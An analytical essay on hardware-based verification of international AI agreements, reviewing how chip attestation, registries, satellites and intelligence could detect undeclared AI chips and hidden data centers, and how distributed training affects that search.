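# Undeclared AI chips and hidden data centers: the gap in hardware-based verification

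## What a chip can prove about itself, and what it cannot prove about others

Hardware-based verification checks whether a state is keeping an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) by examining the chips on which AI systems run. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised processors, usually called AI chips, working together for months. These include Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend line. Chips suit verification better than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, notes that chips are physical objects that states can detect, count and withhold, and that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

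The agreements are still proposals. They might, for instance, cap the size of training runs or require safety tests before a company releases a model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) takes verification to mean that nations can detect non-compliance, ideally early and reliably. Most work so far deals with chips that a state has already reported. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals and found more attention to keeping monitored chips within the rules than to finding hidden ones. The two tasks need different evidence, because a chip with the right security hardware can supply strong evidence about itself but none about an unreported chip in another building.

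### Correct and complete declarations

A chip is declared if a state has reported its existence and location to the other parties or to an inspectorate. It is undeclared if the agreement covers it but its holder has not reported it. A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out.

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask verifiers to check both properties, which they adapted from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspector of civilian nuclear sites. Baker's earlier *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes the nuclear version: states report the amount and location of all their nuclear material, inspectors audit those reports on site, and separate checks look for secret facilities.

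Checks on declared chips can show that none of them did anything forbidden, but the treaty applies to every chip it covers, declared or not. The verifier therefore also needs to know that every covered chip has been declared. Checking the declared chips, however thoroughly, provides no evidence of this, so the verifier needs separate checks for undeclared chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data center, so that an auditor can later challenge a random sample of the records. If a fraction p of the records is false and the auditor draws k of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 draws, an auditor has a 96% chance of exposing a state that falsified one record in a thousand. But the auditor needs a list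 to draw from, and undeclared chips are not on it. The paper places undeclared computing resources "fully outside of the scope of this work".

Some promises can be verified without accounting for every chip. A company that wants to show it ran a particular safety test needs correct records only from the chips that ran it. But a promise that nobody in a country has trained a model above a certain size covers every chip in the country, so undeclared chips are a serious gap. Checks on declared chips are still of some use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers rules against certain new training methods. Monitoring cannot stop a state from developing and using such methods in a small secret data center, but it can keep them off the monitored chips, which would very likely include those in all the largest clusters.

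### One attestation, step by step

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, location, software or workload. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, a 2023 document from the internet's main standards body, set out the general scheme: a device produces "believable information about itself", and a second party appraises that evidence. Nvidia already sells chips that can do this, mainly for customers who want to protect confidential work on machines they do not control. Under a treaty, one round might go like this:

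1. During manufacture, the maker fuses a secret signing key into the chip. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* states that the key never becomes visible to software, firmware or the host machine. The maker also issues a public certificate that matches the key and identifies that one chip.
2. The verifier sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number. This prevents the owner from replaying an old answer.
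3. The chip takes measurements of its firmware and driver software, adds the random number, and signs the result with the secret key.
4. The verifier uses the certificate to check the signature. It also checks that the number in the reply matches the number it sent, a test that appears in Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the company's list of the items in an attestation result.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values for genuine software, which Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* calls "golden" measurements.
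6. The verifier looks up the chip's identity in the registry of declared chips and marks it as present. This step is the treaty's addition to the commercial procedure.

The time a chip takes to reply can also help show where it is. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply to a server at a known location limits how far the chip can be from that server.

Several kinds of cheating would show up. If the owner has altered the software, the measurements do not match. If the owner has moved or unplugged a declared chip, the answer comes late or not at all. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that if a large number of registered chips stopped responding, that would itself alert the authorities.

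Challenging declared chips does not reveal undeclared ones. The verifier has no address for an undeclared chip, so it sends no challenge and expects no reply, and the registry has no entry that would show a reply is missing. If a state declares 100,000 chips and all of them answer correctly, the verifier sees the same result whether the state owns 100,000 chips or 150,000.

An owner who used an attestation service could reveal a hidden chip. Nvidia's remote service collects internet addresses and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU, according to the company's *Introduction* to the service. But the service examines evidence that users choose to submit, and the owner of a secret cluster has no reason to submit any. Many older chips cannot take part in attestation even if their owners are willing. The H100, released in late 2022, was the first AI chip with a full set of these features,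 according to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page by the security software company Edgeless Systems.

The evidence from declared chips is also less firm than the procedure suggests, because it depends entirely on the secret key. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an owner who could extract the key could fake the chip's location. Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security "mixed at best". They cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, despite the module's high certification, and 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies during 2024. The UN brief reports no consensus among experts on whether hardware checks could work between rival states. Some expected two years and tens of millions of dollars to be enough, while others thought it impossible.

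Baker and colleagues discuss "compliance-locking", which means building a chip so that it is useless unless declared. The chip would block forbidden work, or would slow down unless it regularly received a license from the verifier. A hidden cluster of such chips would be of little use to its owner, provided the lock resists tampering. I think this is the best answer chip hardware offers to the problem of undeclared chips, but it only works for chips that have the lock.

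 Verifiers would first have to track down the plants that make AI chips, and perhaps the older clusters too, by other means.

The gap matters because a violator can choose where to cheat. Baker and colleagues reason that the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it at the weakest point. Suppose checks on declared chips would catch 99 violations in 100, and the search for hidden clusters only 30 in 100. A state that knew this would use a hidden cluster, so the regime would catch about 30 violations in 100. The estimate leaves out cost, and a secret cluster may be much more expensive than a false report about a known one.

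### From wafer to server, and four ways to go missing

An AI chip starts on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a fabrication plant prints many copies of the same circuit, called dies. Some dies have defects, and the share that works is the yield. A packaging plant then mounts the good dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. The finished chip goes onto a circuit board, several boards go into a server, and a network joins racks of servers into a cluster. A data center houses one or more clusters.

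Few firms can do the hardest steps in making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten count three makers of HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and one maker of the most advanced lithography machines, the Dutch company ASML. TSMC makes almost all advanced processor dies and dominates the packaging. A chip registry looks practical because so few firms are involved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction with the accounts inspectors keep of nuclear material.

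Before a chip has its key, an inspector can only count objects, and without knowing the yield, the inspector can't be sure how many working chips to expect. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each, a 60% yield gives 36,000 working dies and an 80% yield gives 48,000. An inspector who knows the number of wafers but not the yield cannot tell whether 12,000 chips are missing or never worked.

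Undeclared stocks can arise in four ways:

- A state can hold chips back from its first declaration. The initial inventory, meaning the count of chips that exist when the agreement begins, includes chips that changed hands before anyone kept a registry. Baker and colleagues concede that existing chips "would be a challenge", though verifiers could perhaps trace many of them after the fact.
- Someone can divert chips from known production, before or after they enter the registry. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes random inspections of fabrication plants to check that their production lines are not turning out unregistered chips.
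- Smugglers can take chips across a border into a country that was not supposed to have them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine location checks on exported chips as one remedy.
- A state can make chips in a plant that nobody monitors. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret plant could not make frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex. A plant does not have to be secret to be unmonitored, however. Its owner may simply refuse to let inspectors in.

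Chips that a state holds back when it enters the agreement are a one-time problem. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip is monitored, the search for hidden capacity is necessary only at that point. But if chips leak from production or trade, the search has to continue indefinitely.

### A secret building or a hidden room

A covert facility is any site that holds or uses undeclared chips. It can be a secret building or a concealed part of a known one. Baker and colleagues treat the two cases separately because they are found by different means.

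A verifier has to search a whole country to find a secret data center. States would rely partly on national technical means, the tools they use to watch other states without those states' cooperation, such as satellites and the interception of communications. If undeclared chips are inside a declared data center, the verifier already knows the location, but satellite images won't reveal the chips because the building is expected to be large, hot and power-hungry. The useful checks are therefore on the ground. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear plants during construction and compare the building with its design to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest the same for data centers, though only as a supplement to stronger methods. Attestation doesn't reveal the chips in this case either, because the verifier sends no challenge to an undeclared rack, even if it is next to a declared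 one.

### The scale of known data centers

Analysts state computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e) because chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to mean much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100e as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. The unit does not account for memory or how well the chips are connected.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of large data centers from satellite images, permits and company documents. In late November 2026 Epoch AI listed these as the five largest by computing power:

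| Data center | Owner | Computing power (H100e) | IT power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

IT power is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone; cooling and other equipment add another 20 to 50%. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). By the same page's account, its estimates are off by a factor of 1.4 or less in about 80% of cases, though the owners of these sites are mostly not trying to hide them.

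Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity. New Carlisle draws more power than Abilene but has a fifth less computing capacity. At the ratios in the table, the hardware in a cluster of 10,000 H100e would need 8 to 13 megawatts. Such a cluster would meet Baker and colleagues' threshold for large-scale computing, which is thousands of high-end chips, but it would have less than 1% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

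According to Epoch AI, the largest single data center had the computing power of about 100,000 H100e in September 2024, and that record has doubled every seven months since. A hidden cluster of that size would now have about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

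## How the published verification designs deal with undeclared chips

Researchers have published detailed designs for verifying AI agreements since 2023, and most treat undeclared chips in much the same way. Verifiers would track chips from the factory onward so that few could go missing, and would rely on satellites, spies and informants to find the rest. The researchers disagree about how much a search for hidden sites can add, and several say it could fail against a state that tries hard to hide them.

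### A register and random checks

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early verification design, deals mainly with checking what known chips have computed, but it also needs a reliable register of a country's chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how Shavit would test the register. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the chips listed at a building, then confirm that the operator can produce each of those chips.

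Suppose a state has moved M of its N registered chips to a secret site. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing, an inspector has to check ln(0.1) / ln(1 − M/N) registered chips chosen at random. That is 230 checks if 10,000 chips out of a million are gone, and about 2,300 if 1,000 are gone.

The number of inspections looks manageable even on a very large scale. For a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, Baker calculates that inspectors would need to check between 58,000 and 580,000 a year, depending on how many chips a serious violation takes. Nuclear inspectors, by Baker's rough estimate, already examine about 140,000 items a year. However, like other checks on declared chips, these inspections cannot reveal a chip that was never registered.

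Baker made the random check part of a much larger plan, meant to show what verifiers could do with methods that have worked in nuclear arms control. Baker says the plan is not a policy proposal. Under it, states would report every cutting-edge AI chip and every machine that makes them. They would keep the chips only in factories, data centers, storage, scrapping facilities and, for a limited time, vehicles.

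Baker first considers how a state could get undeclared chips. It could understate a factory's output, put extra machines in a known factory, or build a secret one. It could also take finished chips from a data center or a truck, or keep chips it claimed to have melted down. Baker proposes at least two checks for each route. For example, instruments on the production line would record a factory's output, and inspectors at the gates would look for shipments the factory had not reported.

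Baker then supposes that some chips get through anyway. Challenge inspections, satellites and records of data center equipment sales could expose a secret data center. In known data centers, inspectors would count the chips in the server rooms, search the rooms that supposedly hold none, and watch the exits so that nobody could move chips out to avoid the inspection.

Baker counts at least five layers of defense against hidden stocks of chips, and sees good reasons to "tentatively consider the verification system described above highly reliable". This seems too generous for chips that are already hidden, because the search for secret data centers is not among the layers Baker rates most highly. Those layers, which Baker gives at least a 90% chance of detecting each attempt, are production-line instruments, searches for extra chip-making machines, random checks of registered chips, and a waiting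 period before scrapping.

Baker also argues that a chip at an undeclared site must have come from either secret production or a declared site. That is true once the register is complete, but it leaves out chips that a state bought before the agreement and never reported. There could be many of these, since Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data center GPUs in 2023 alone, according to one estimate cited in a later RAND paper by Baker and colleagues. Only the less reliable half of the plan would help with chips bought before the agreement.

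The plan requires extensive access, since inspectors and cameras would follow chips through factories, data centers and vehicles. Baker thinks states might accept this. Nearly all states have agreed to disclose their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Challenge inspections also require a lead. Baker finds that in the nuclear case, leads have come mainly from national intelligence agencies.

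### Ten methods, sorted by access

Wasil and three co-authors took access as their starting point in 2024. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods into three groups, according to whose cooperation they require:

- **National technical means** need no permission from the suspected state. The paper puts five methods here: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
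- **Access-dependent methods** need that state's consent. They are inspections of data centers, of chip factories and of AI developers.
- **Hardware-dependent methods** need chip makers to build in special features, so that chips either report their location or raise an alarm when someone uses them for forbidden work.

The first group matters most for undeclared chips, because a verifier can use it without knowing where to look. Inspections mostly begin at sites the state has declared, except for challenge inspections, which require a prior suspicion. The hardware methods miss the many advanced chips already in circulation that lack the right features.

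Each of the five unilateral methods relies on a different kind of evidence. Customs records might show that a country has imported far more GPUs than its declared data centers need, but they would not show chips made domestically. Banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware, unless the buyer hides its identity by using other companies. Whistleblowers might know about a secret site, but a determined state could keep its employees from contacting the verifier. The paper suggests that regular interviews would help, but the state would have to allow them, so whistleblowing is less unilateral than its inclusion in the list implies.

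The paper concedes that no single method is "foolproof" and that national technical means are limited against "concerted attempts at concealment". This is a serious limitation because a state with an undeclared cluster would try to conceal it. The paper proposes combining methods so that each covers gaps in the others.

How much it helps to combine methods depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five unilateral methods had a 30% chance of exposing a hidden cluster. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. If whatever defeated one method always defeated the others too, the chance would stay at 30%. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between. A state that used its own chips, for instance, would leave little trace in customs records or the reports of foreign banks, but it would still need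 electricity and staff.

### Tracking chips or looking for data centers

Scher and Thiergart firmly favor tracking chips in a report they finished in November 2024 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They assume an opponent that might spend billions of dollars to evade the rules.

Their near-term plan needs political will but no new technology:

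1. States report the data centers where they keep AI chips.
2. Inspectors visit these sites, count the chips and check a random sample against a register.
3. Cameras and guarded perimeters make sure that the chips stay where they are.
4. Inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center.

Chips that prove their own location could later replace some of the visits, but the paper estimated that secure versions were at least two years away. It also proposes that owners move their chips into fewer countries and fewer buildings, so that inspectors would have fewer sites to guard. Owners could still rent out the computing power to anyone.

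Intelligence agencies would also look for secret data centers, but Scher and Thiergart call this search "unlikely to be the load-bearing part of a verification regime". They give three arguments for prioritizing chips.

Scher and Thiergart's most important argument is that small sites may escape detection. Distributed training lets several sites work on one model, so a state could divide 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. They think a state could probably hide each of these sites. If splitting the chips up made training 30% more expensive, a state that badly wanted the result would pay the extra. They accept that a search might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

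A single small site may be hard to find, but splitting a cluster across 20 sites gives a verifier 20 chances to find one. If each site had an independent 5% chance of discovery, the verifier would find at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Finding one would be enough to prove a violation. The real figure would probably be lower, because the same agency would hide all the sites in similar ways, and a method that missed one would tend to miss the rest. Still, each additional site adds some risk of discovery, and splitting up a cluster also costs money.

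Scher and Thiergart also point out that an agreement on AI concerns AI chips, which most data centers don't have. They cite estimates that the world has tens of thousands of data centers and that more than 80% of the industry's electricity goes to non-AI work. That percentage is from 2024, and AI's share has very likely grown since then. Some data centers run classified government networks, which a state would be reluctant to open to inspectors.

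This is a good reason to track chips instead of inspecting every data center, but it has little bearing on undeclared chips, because a verifier cannot track a chip it does not know exists. It is also not always clear which chips to track. Scher and Thiergart warn that verification would face major problems if someone could pool ordinary gaming cards for a large training run.

Scher and Thiergart's best argument is that a modest inspectorate could watch every factory that fabricates cutting-edge AI chips, because they count fewer than 20. That number depends on what counts as cutting-edge. Baker noted in 2023 that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the Chinese firm SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern plants, so the list would grow if less advanced plants could make useful AI chips. Scher and Thiergart also worry that highly capable AI might help a state find other ways to make chips.

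Monitoring chip factories does not account for chips made before the monitoring began. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that millions of AI chips already exist and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. Finding them would take self-reporting, intelligence work and whistleblowers, a combination they consider less reliable than monitoring production. They therefore urge governments to start locating chips before there is any agreement, for example by tracking the resale of Nvidia's H100 chips and requiring owners of smaller data centers to report those facilities.

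The three arguments show that it is better to keep chips from disappearing than to look for them afterwards. Verifiers still need to search, however, because chips made before the agreement, or in a factory that nobody monitors, never enter the accounts. Verifiers have to find those chips where they are stored or used.

A search for sites would be useful even if every chip had once been registered. If the accounts show that 20,000 chips are missing, they do not show where the chips are or whether they still work, and inspectors need a building to visit. A search also uses different evidence from the chip accounts, so it might succeed even if someone has falsified them. Scher and Thiergart accept the general point and recommend monitoring both chips and data center construction, so the dispute is over emphasis. Their emphasis seems right, because AI chips are hard to tell from other computers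 at a distance.

### How many of RAND's six layers would find a hidden cluster

The RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues, from July 2025, is the most systematic of the designs. It covers large-scale computing (thousands of high-end chips for several months) and divides the verifier's task into four subgoals:

- **1A:** Declared work is what the state says it is.
- **1B:** Declared work follows the rules.
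- **2A:** Declared clusters are not doing any large-scale work that the state has left out.
- **2B:** There are no undeclared large-scale clusters, either inside known data centers or anywhere else.

If all four hold, a state has no large-scale computing left to break the rules with. The paper identifies one loophole: a state might stay just below the threshold on two subgoals at once by combining unreported work on its declared chips with a small hidden cluster. It suggests closing this loophole by setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall limit.

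The paper's main finding is that states could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of verification. One is security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, one with taps that record the data passing between chips and the other with sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. A full version of each layer could verify compliance on its own, so each must include something that addresses subgoal 2B.

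The three technical layers deal with undeclared chips in ways their names do not suggest. The first relies on compliance-locked chips, which will not run forbidden work wherever they are. The other two rely on taps and sensors, which a verifier cannot attach to a cluster it has not found, so the design adds two different mechanisms to those layers. One is a compliance lock on the whole server instead of the chip. The other is a chain-of-custody check, in which verifiers confirm the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. By the paper's own account, this check fits the heading of "off-chip" verification only loosely.

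The paper reports that tamper-proofing faces major technical challenges. Existing chips have no tamper-proof locks, so detecting a hidden cluster of them depends on the custody check and the three personnel layers. The custody check is essentially the one Scher and Thiergart propose, and it has the same difficulty accounting for chips sold before the records began.

The paper rates all three personnel layers as having "unclear effectiveness". Whistleblower programs depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie. Intelligence agencies may be able to work without the suspected state's cooperation, but other countries would find it hard to check their reports. A state could weaken all three layers by limiting the project to a small group of carefully chosen people and keeping them under watch. Whistleblowing would then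 be less likely, interviews less revealing and spying harder.

Verifiers therefore have closer to two independent chances of finding an old hidden cluster than six. They can check records, which probably have gaps, and they can rely on people, who may not talk. The paper's claim of substantial redundancy is much better supported for declared chips. It would also become stronger for new chips over time if manufacturers adopted the locks and verifiers followed every chip from the start.

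Satellite images are one of 15 supplementary mechanisms rather than a layer of their own. The list also includes inspections of suspect sites, public information and the records of companies that supply data centers. A mechanism is on this list because it covers too little or is "clearly circumventable even if implemented well". The authors think satellite images and inspections would work poorly against well-hidden sites and training spread over many small clusters. They argue that custody checks and whistleblowers could still work in those cases.

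Supplements can still strengthen the other layers. A state that builds in an unusual place to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with the right experience, whose staff might reveal the project. Even an ambiguous image gives the verifier grounds to ask for an explanation and then for a closer look. Baker and colleagues envisage this kind of escalation, which starts with requests for clarification, moves to focused investigations and, if doubts remain, leads to temporary shutdowns of AI clusters or partial penalties.

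### The optimistic case

In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify many AI agreements "even without speculative advances in verification technology". They thought a few years of serious work would also let states verify rules on how data centers develop and run AI.

The conclusion deserves weight because the authors deliberately chose assumptions that make the problem harder. They assumed that training works almost as well across many small sites as in one large one, so small data centers need monitoring too. They also assumed that better algorithms may quickly make a given number of chips more capable, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even this work.

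However, these assumptions don't include a state starting out with a large stock of hidden chips. The assumption about small sites does make hidden clusters harder to find, but the technical proposals are for checking the work of known data centers without exposing secrets. They call for inspecting all the hardware in those data centers and monitoring it continuously. A separate data center, built and guarded jointly, would then test whether the work followed the rules.

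The finding also varies with the type of agreement. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify agreements to pool resources and, within political limits, agreements to share knowledge or transfer chips. They think states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Undeclared chips matter most for these rules, since a hidden cluster does not break a promise to pool chips.

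To catch undeclared sites, Harack and colleagues rely mainly on satellites and intelligence operations, which states can use on their own. Information about a country's electricity supply could also help. They describe these methods as crucial for limiting false or incomplete declarations, but acknowledge that a state can easily show that it has a data center and would find it much harder to produce convincing evidence that it has no others.

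The published designs partly address undeclared chips by relying on the fact that a state's computing power is finite. If a state has T chips in total and inspectors have confirmed D of them, it can have hidden at most T − D. Each additional chip the inspectors account for lowers the maximum computing power available to a secret project.

Nobody knows exactly how many chips a state has. Suppose analysts think it has a million, give or take 10%, and inspectors have confirmed 950,000. The state could be hiding up to 150,000 chips or none at all. Inspectors would need a better estimate of the total to narrow that range, since checking the same 950,000 more carefully would not help. Harack and colleagues add that secret production could make the whole calculation misleading. They are somewhat reassured that a state cannot spend the same money and skilled labor on both known and secret factories.

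Harack and colleagues suggest an idea that might make undeclared sites harder to recognize. Armies may not want rivals to know where their AI chips are, so the suggestion is to research monitored data centers in containers, which an army could move to undisclosed places. This might persuade armies to accept verification. But if declared chips can legally be in secret places, a verifier that finds AI chips in an unlisted building would have to show that they were undeclared before it could conclude that anyone had cheated.

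A treaty that used the 2026 fingerprinting scheme by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues to enforce a national limit on training would have to borrow its search for hidden chips from one of the other designs:

| Design | How it deals with undeclared chips | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit (2023) | Random checks against a register | Data centers | Misses chips that were never on the register |
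| Baker (2023) | Factory monitoring, random checks, satellites, challenge inspections | Factories, data centers, vehicles, suspect sites | Best checks miss chips from before the agreement |
| *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) | Ten methods in combination | None for five methods; consent or special chips for the rest | Unilateral methods are limited against deliberate concealment |
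| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Tracking chips from the factory | Factories and data centers | Existing chips are hard to find |
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Custody checks, locked hardware, whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Factories, data centers and staff; none for intelligence | Existing chips; unclear effectiveness of personnel layers |
| Harack and colleagues (2025) | Satellites and intelligence as a check on declarations | None for this part | Hard to prove that no hidden site exists |
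| Cankaya and colleagues (2026) | Outside the scope | Declared data centers | Needs another method for hidden chips |

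## How small a hidden cluster can be and still matter

The search gets harder as the smallest cluster worth finding gets smaller. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published by MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives a rough scale based on judgment rather than measurement. It describes data centers with 100,000 AI chips as easy to find and those with 10,000 as probably still fairly easy. It leaves the difficulty at 1,000 chips uncertain and says the search may become quite difficult below 100. For the smaller sites, it also assumes help from domestic authorities, who could demand sales records or question technicians, but a government that was hiding the chips itself would not provide that help.

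Small clusters can matter to verifiers because dangerous AI may not always need a large one. Distributed training lets several small sites do the work of a large one, and better algorithms reduce the total computing power a given model needs.

### Why distance used to matter

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, chips process a batch of text, work out how each parameter should change to improve the model's predictions, and apply the changes. They repeat this step many thousands of times. When several groups of chips share the work, each group usually holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The groups combine their changes before the next step so their copies stay identical.

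Each exchange is about as large as the model, so ordinary training needs very fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model with 671 billion parameters. Over a home connection of 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take about 8 days. Training would need some 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges rarer:

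1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains alone, on its own data, for H steps.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved and sends the difference.
4. The sites average these differences, use the average to update the shared model, and start again.

Traffic falls by a factor of H, the number of steps between exchanges. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments raised H to as much as 500 with only a small loss in quality.

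Later methods also shrink each exchange. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) sent only the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096. Each change took 14 bits (2 for the value and 12 for its position), so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times fewer. Because the sites exchanged changes only every 30 steps, total traffic was about 4,400 times lower than with full exchanges at every step. Each site kept track of what it had left out and added it to later exchanges.

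### What researchers have trained this way

| Run | Model size (parameters) | Sites | Communication | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | Every 100 steps, at 8 bits per number | Chips idle about 18% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20, with at least 8 B200s each | Every 30 steps, compressed 146 times | Chips idle about 5.5% of the time |
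| Google, comparison tests (2026) | 2, 5 and 9 billion | 8 separate groups of chips | 0.84 instead of 198 gigabits per second, in simulation | Almost none on benchmarks |
| Google, long-distance run (2026) | 12 billion | 4 US regions | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | None reported |

Covenant-72B is the most informative of these runs because it combined a fairly large model with ordinary internet links. Its sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data center on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models differ in data and training recipe, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of distance. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so matching it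 is a modest achievement by 2026 standards.

Training a model over the internet can also fail. When Lidin and colleagues tested Consilience, an earlier 40-billion-parameter model trained this way, it scored 24.2% on MMLU, where random guessing would give 25%.

Two companies report larger models. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announces distributed training at the scale of 100 billion parameters. 0G says its DiLoCoX framework reached 107 billion in 2025, but presents this as a demonstration of the framework and acknowledges that Covenant-72B produced a working model anyone can download.

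Google's experiments are better controlled, though the models are smaller. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, trained models of three sizes both in the ordinary way and with eight separate groups of chips, and the results were about equal at each size. The company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives average benchmark scores of 64.4% for ordinary training and 64.1% for the new method. It also describes a 12-billion-parameter run across four regions, which used bandwidth that existing links between data centers can supply.

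In the Google experiments, the method also worked with a mixture of chip generations running at different speeds, so a hidden stock would not have to be uniform. Training continued even when whole groups of chips dropped out, so if inspectors shut down one site of a secret project, the other sites could carry on.

None of these runs came close to the frontier. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest models overall. Their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold at the frontier, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade.

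That forecast offers limited reassurance for a treaty, because it rests on volunteers and small companies being unable to gather enough chips. Epoch AI thought that training at frontier scale over the internet was likely feasible and that bandwidth would probably not be the obstacle. A state with a large undeclared stock would already have the chips, and it could afford better links than volunteers can.

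Much larger runs also provide some evidence. Scher and Thiergart point out that Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, with public estimates of 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips each. Google used a fast private network and ordinary step-by-step synchronization. Developers have trained smaller models over slow links, but nobody has publicly trained a leading model that way.

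Reinforcement learning may be even easier to spread out. In this later stage of training, a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the best ones. Most of the computation goes into generating attempts, and machines can do this separately, each using a slightly outdated copy of the model. Epoch AI describes a 2025 run called INTELLECT-2 that used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model.

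### Twenty sites of 5,000 chips

Scher and Thiergart assumed that splitting 100,000 H100s among 20 sites, each drawing about 6 megawatts, would add 30% to the cost of training. The experiments give some idea of whether that figure is realistic.

Part of the penalty is time that chips spend waiting. This was small in Covenant-72B, where chips were busy 94.5% of the time, so training took about 6% longer than it would have without the waiting. The rest comes from the training itself, because the model improves less from the same amount of computation when sites train for many steps without sharing updates.

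Epoch AI cites a 2025 study in which training across eight sites instead of one was equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in training computation. Epoch AI extrapolates this to a factor of 6 at 10,000 sites. Both figures fit a penalty of n^0.195 for n sites. For 20 sites, this formula gives a factor of 1.8, or 80% more computation, well above Scher and Thiergart's 30%.

The newer Google experiments point to a smaller penalty. Eight groups of chips did about as well as one group with the same amount of training, and Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that their method's relative performance improved as models grew. But average benchmark scores can hide a real difference in efficiency. These results are consistent with a penalty of a few percent to about 80%, and none came from sites with thousands of chips each.

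If the higher figure is right, a run that would take 100 days at one site would take 180 days at 20. To finish in 100 days, the state would need more sites, and each one would raise the penalty a little further. On the same curve, it would need about 41 sites, with 205,000 chips in all.

An 80% penalty would probably not stop a state that badly wanted the model, so Scher and Thiergart's conclusion still holds. But the penalty would help the verifier. If each site had the same 5% chance of being discovered, going from 20 sites to 41 would raise the chance of finding at least one from 64% to 88%. The state could avoid the extra sites by accepting a longer training run, but that would give whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more time.

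### A threshold that loses value every year

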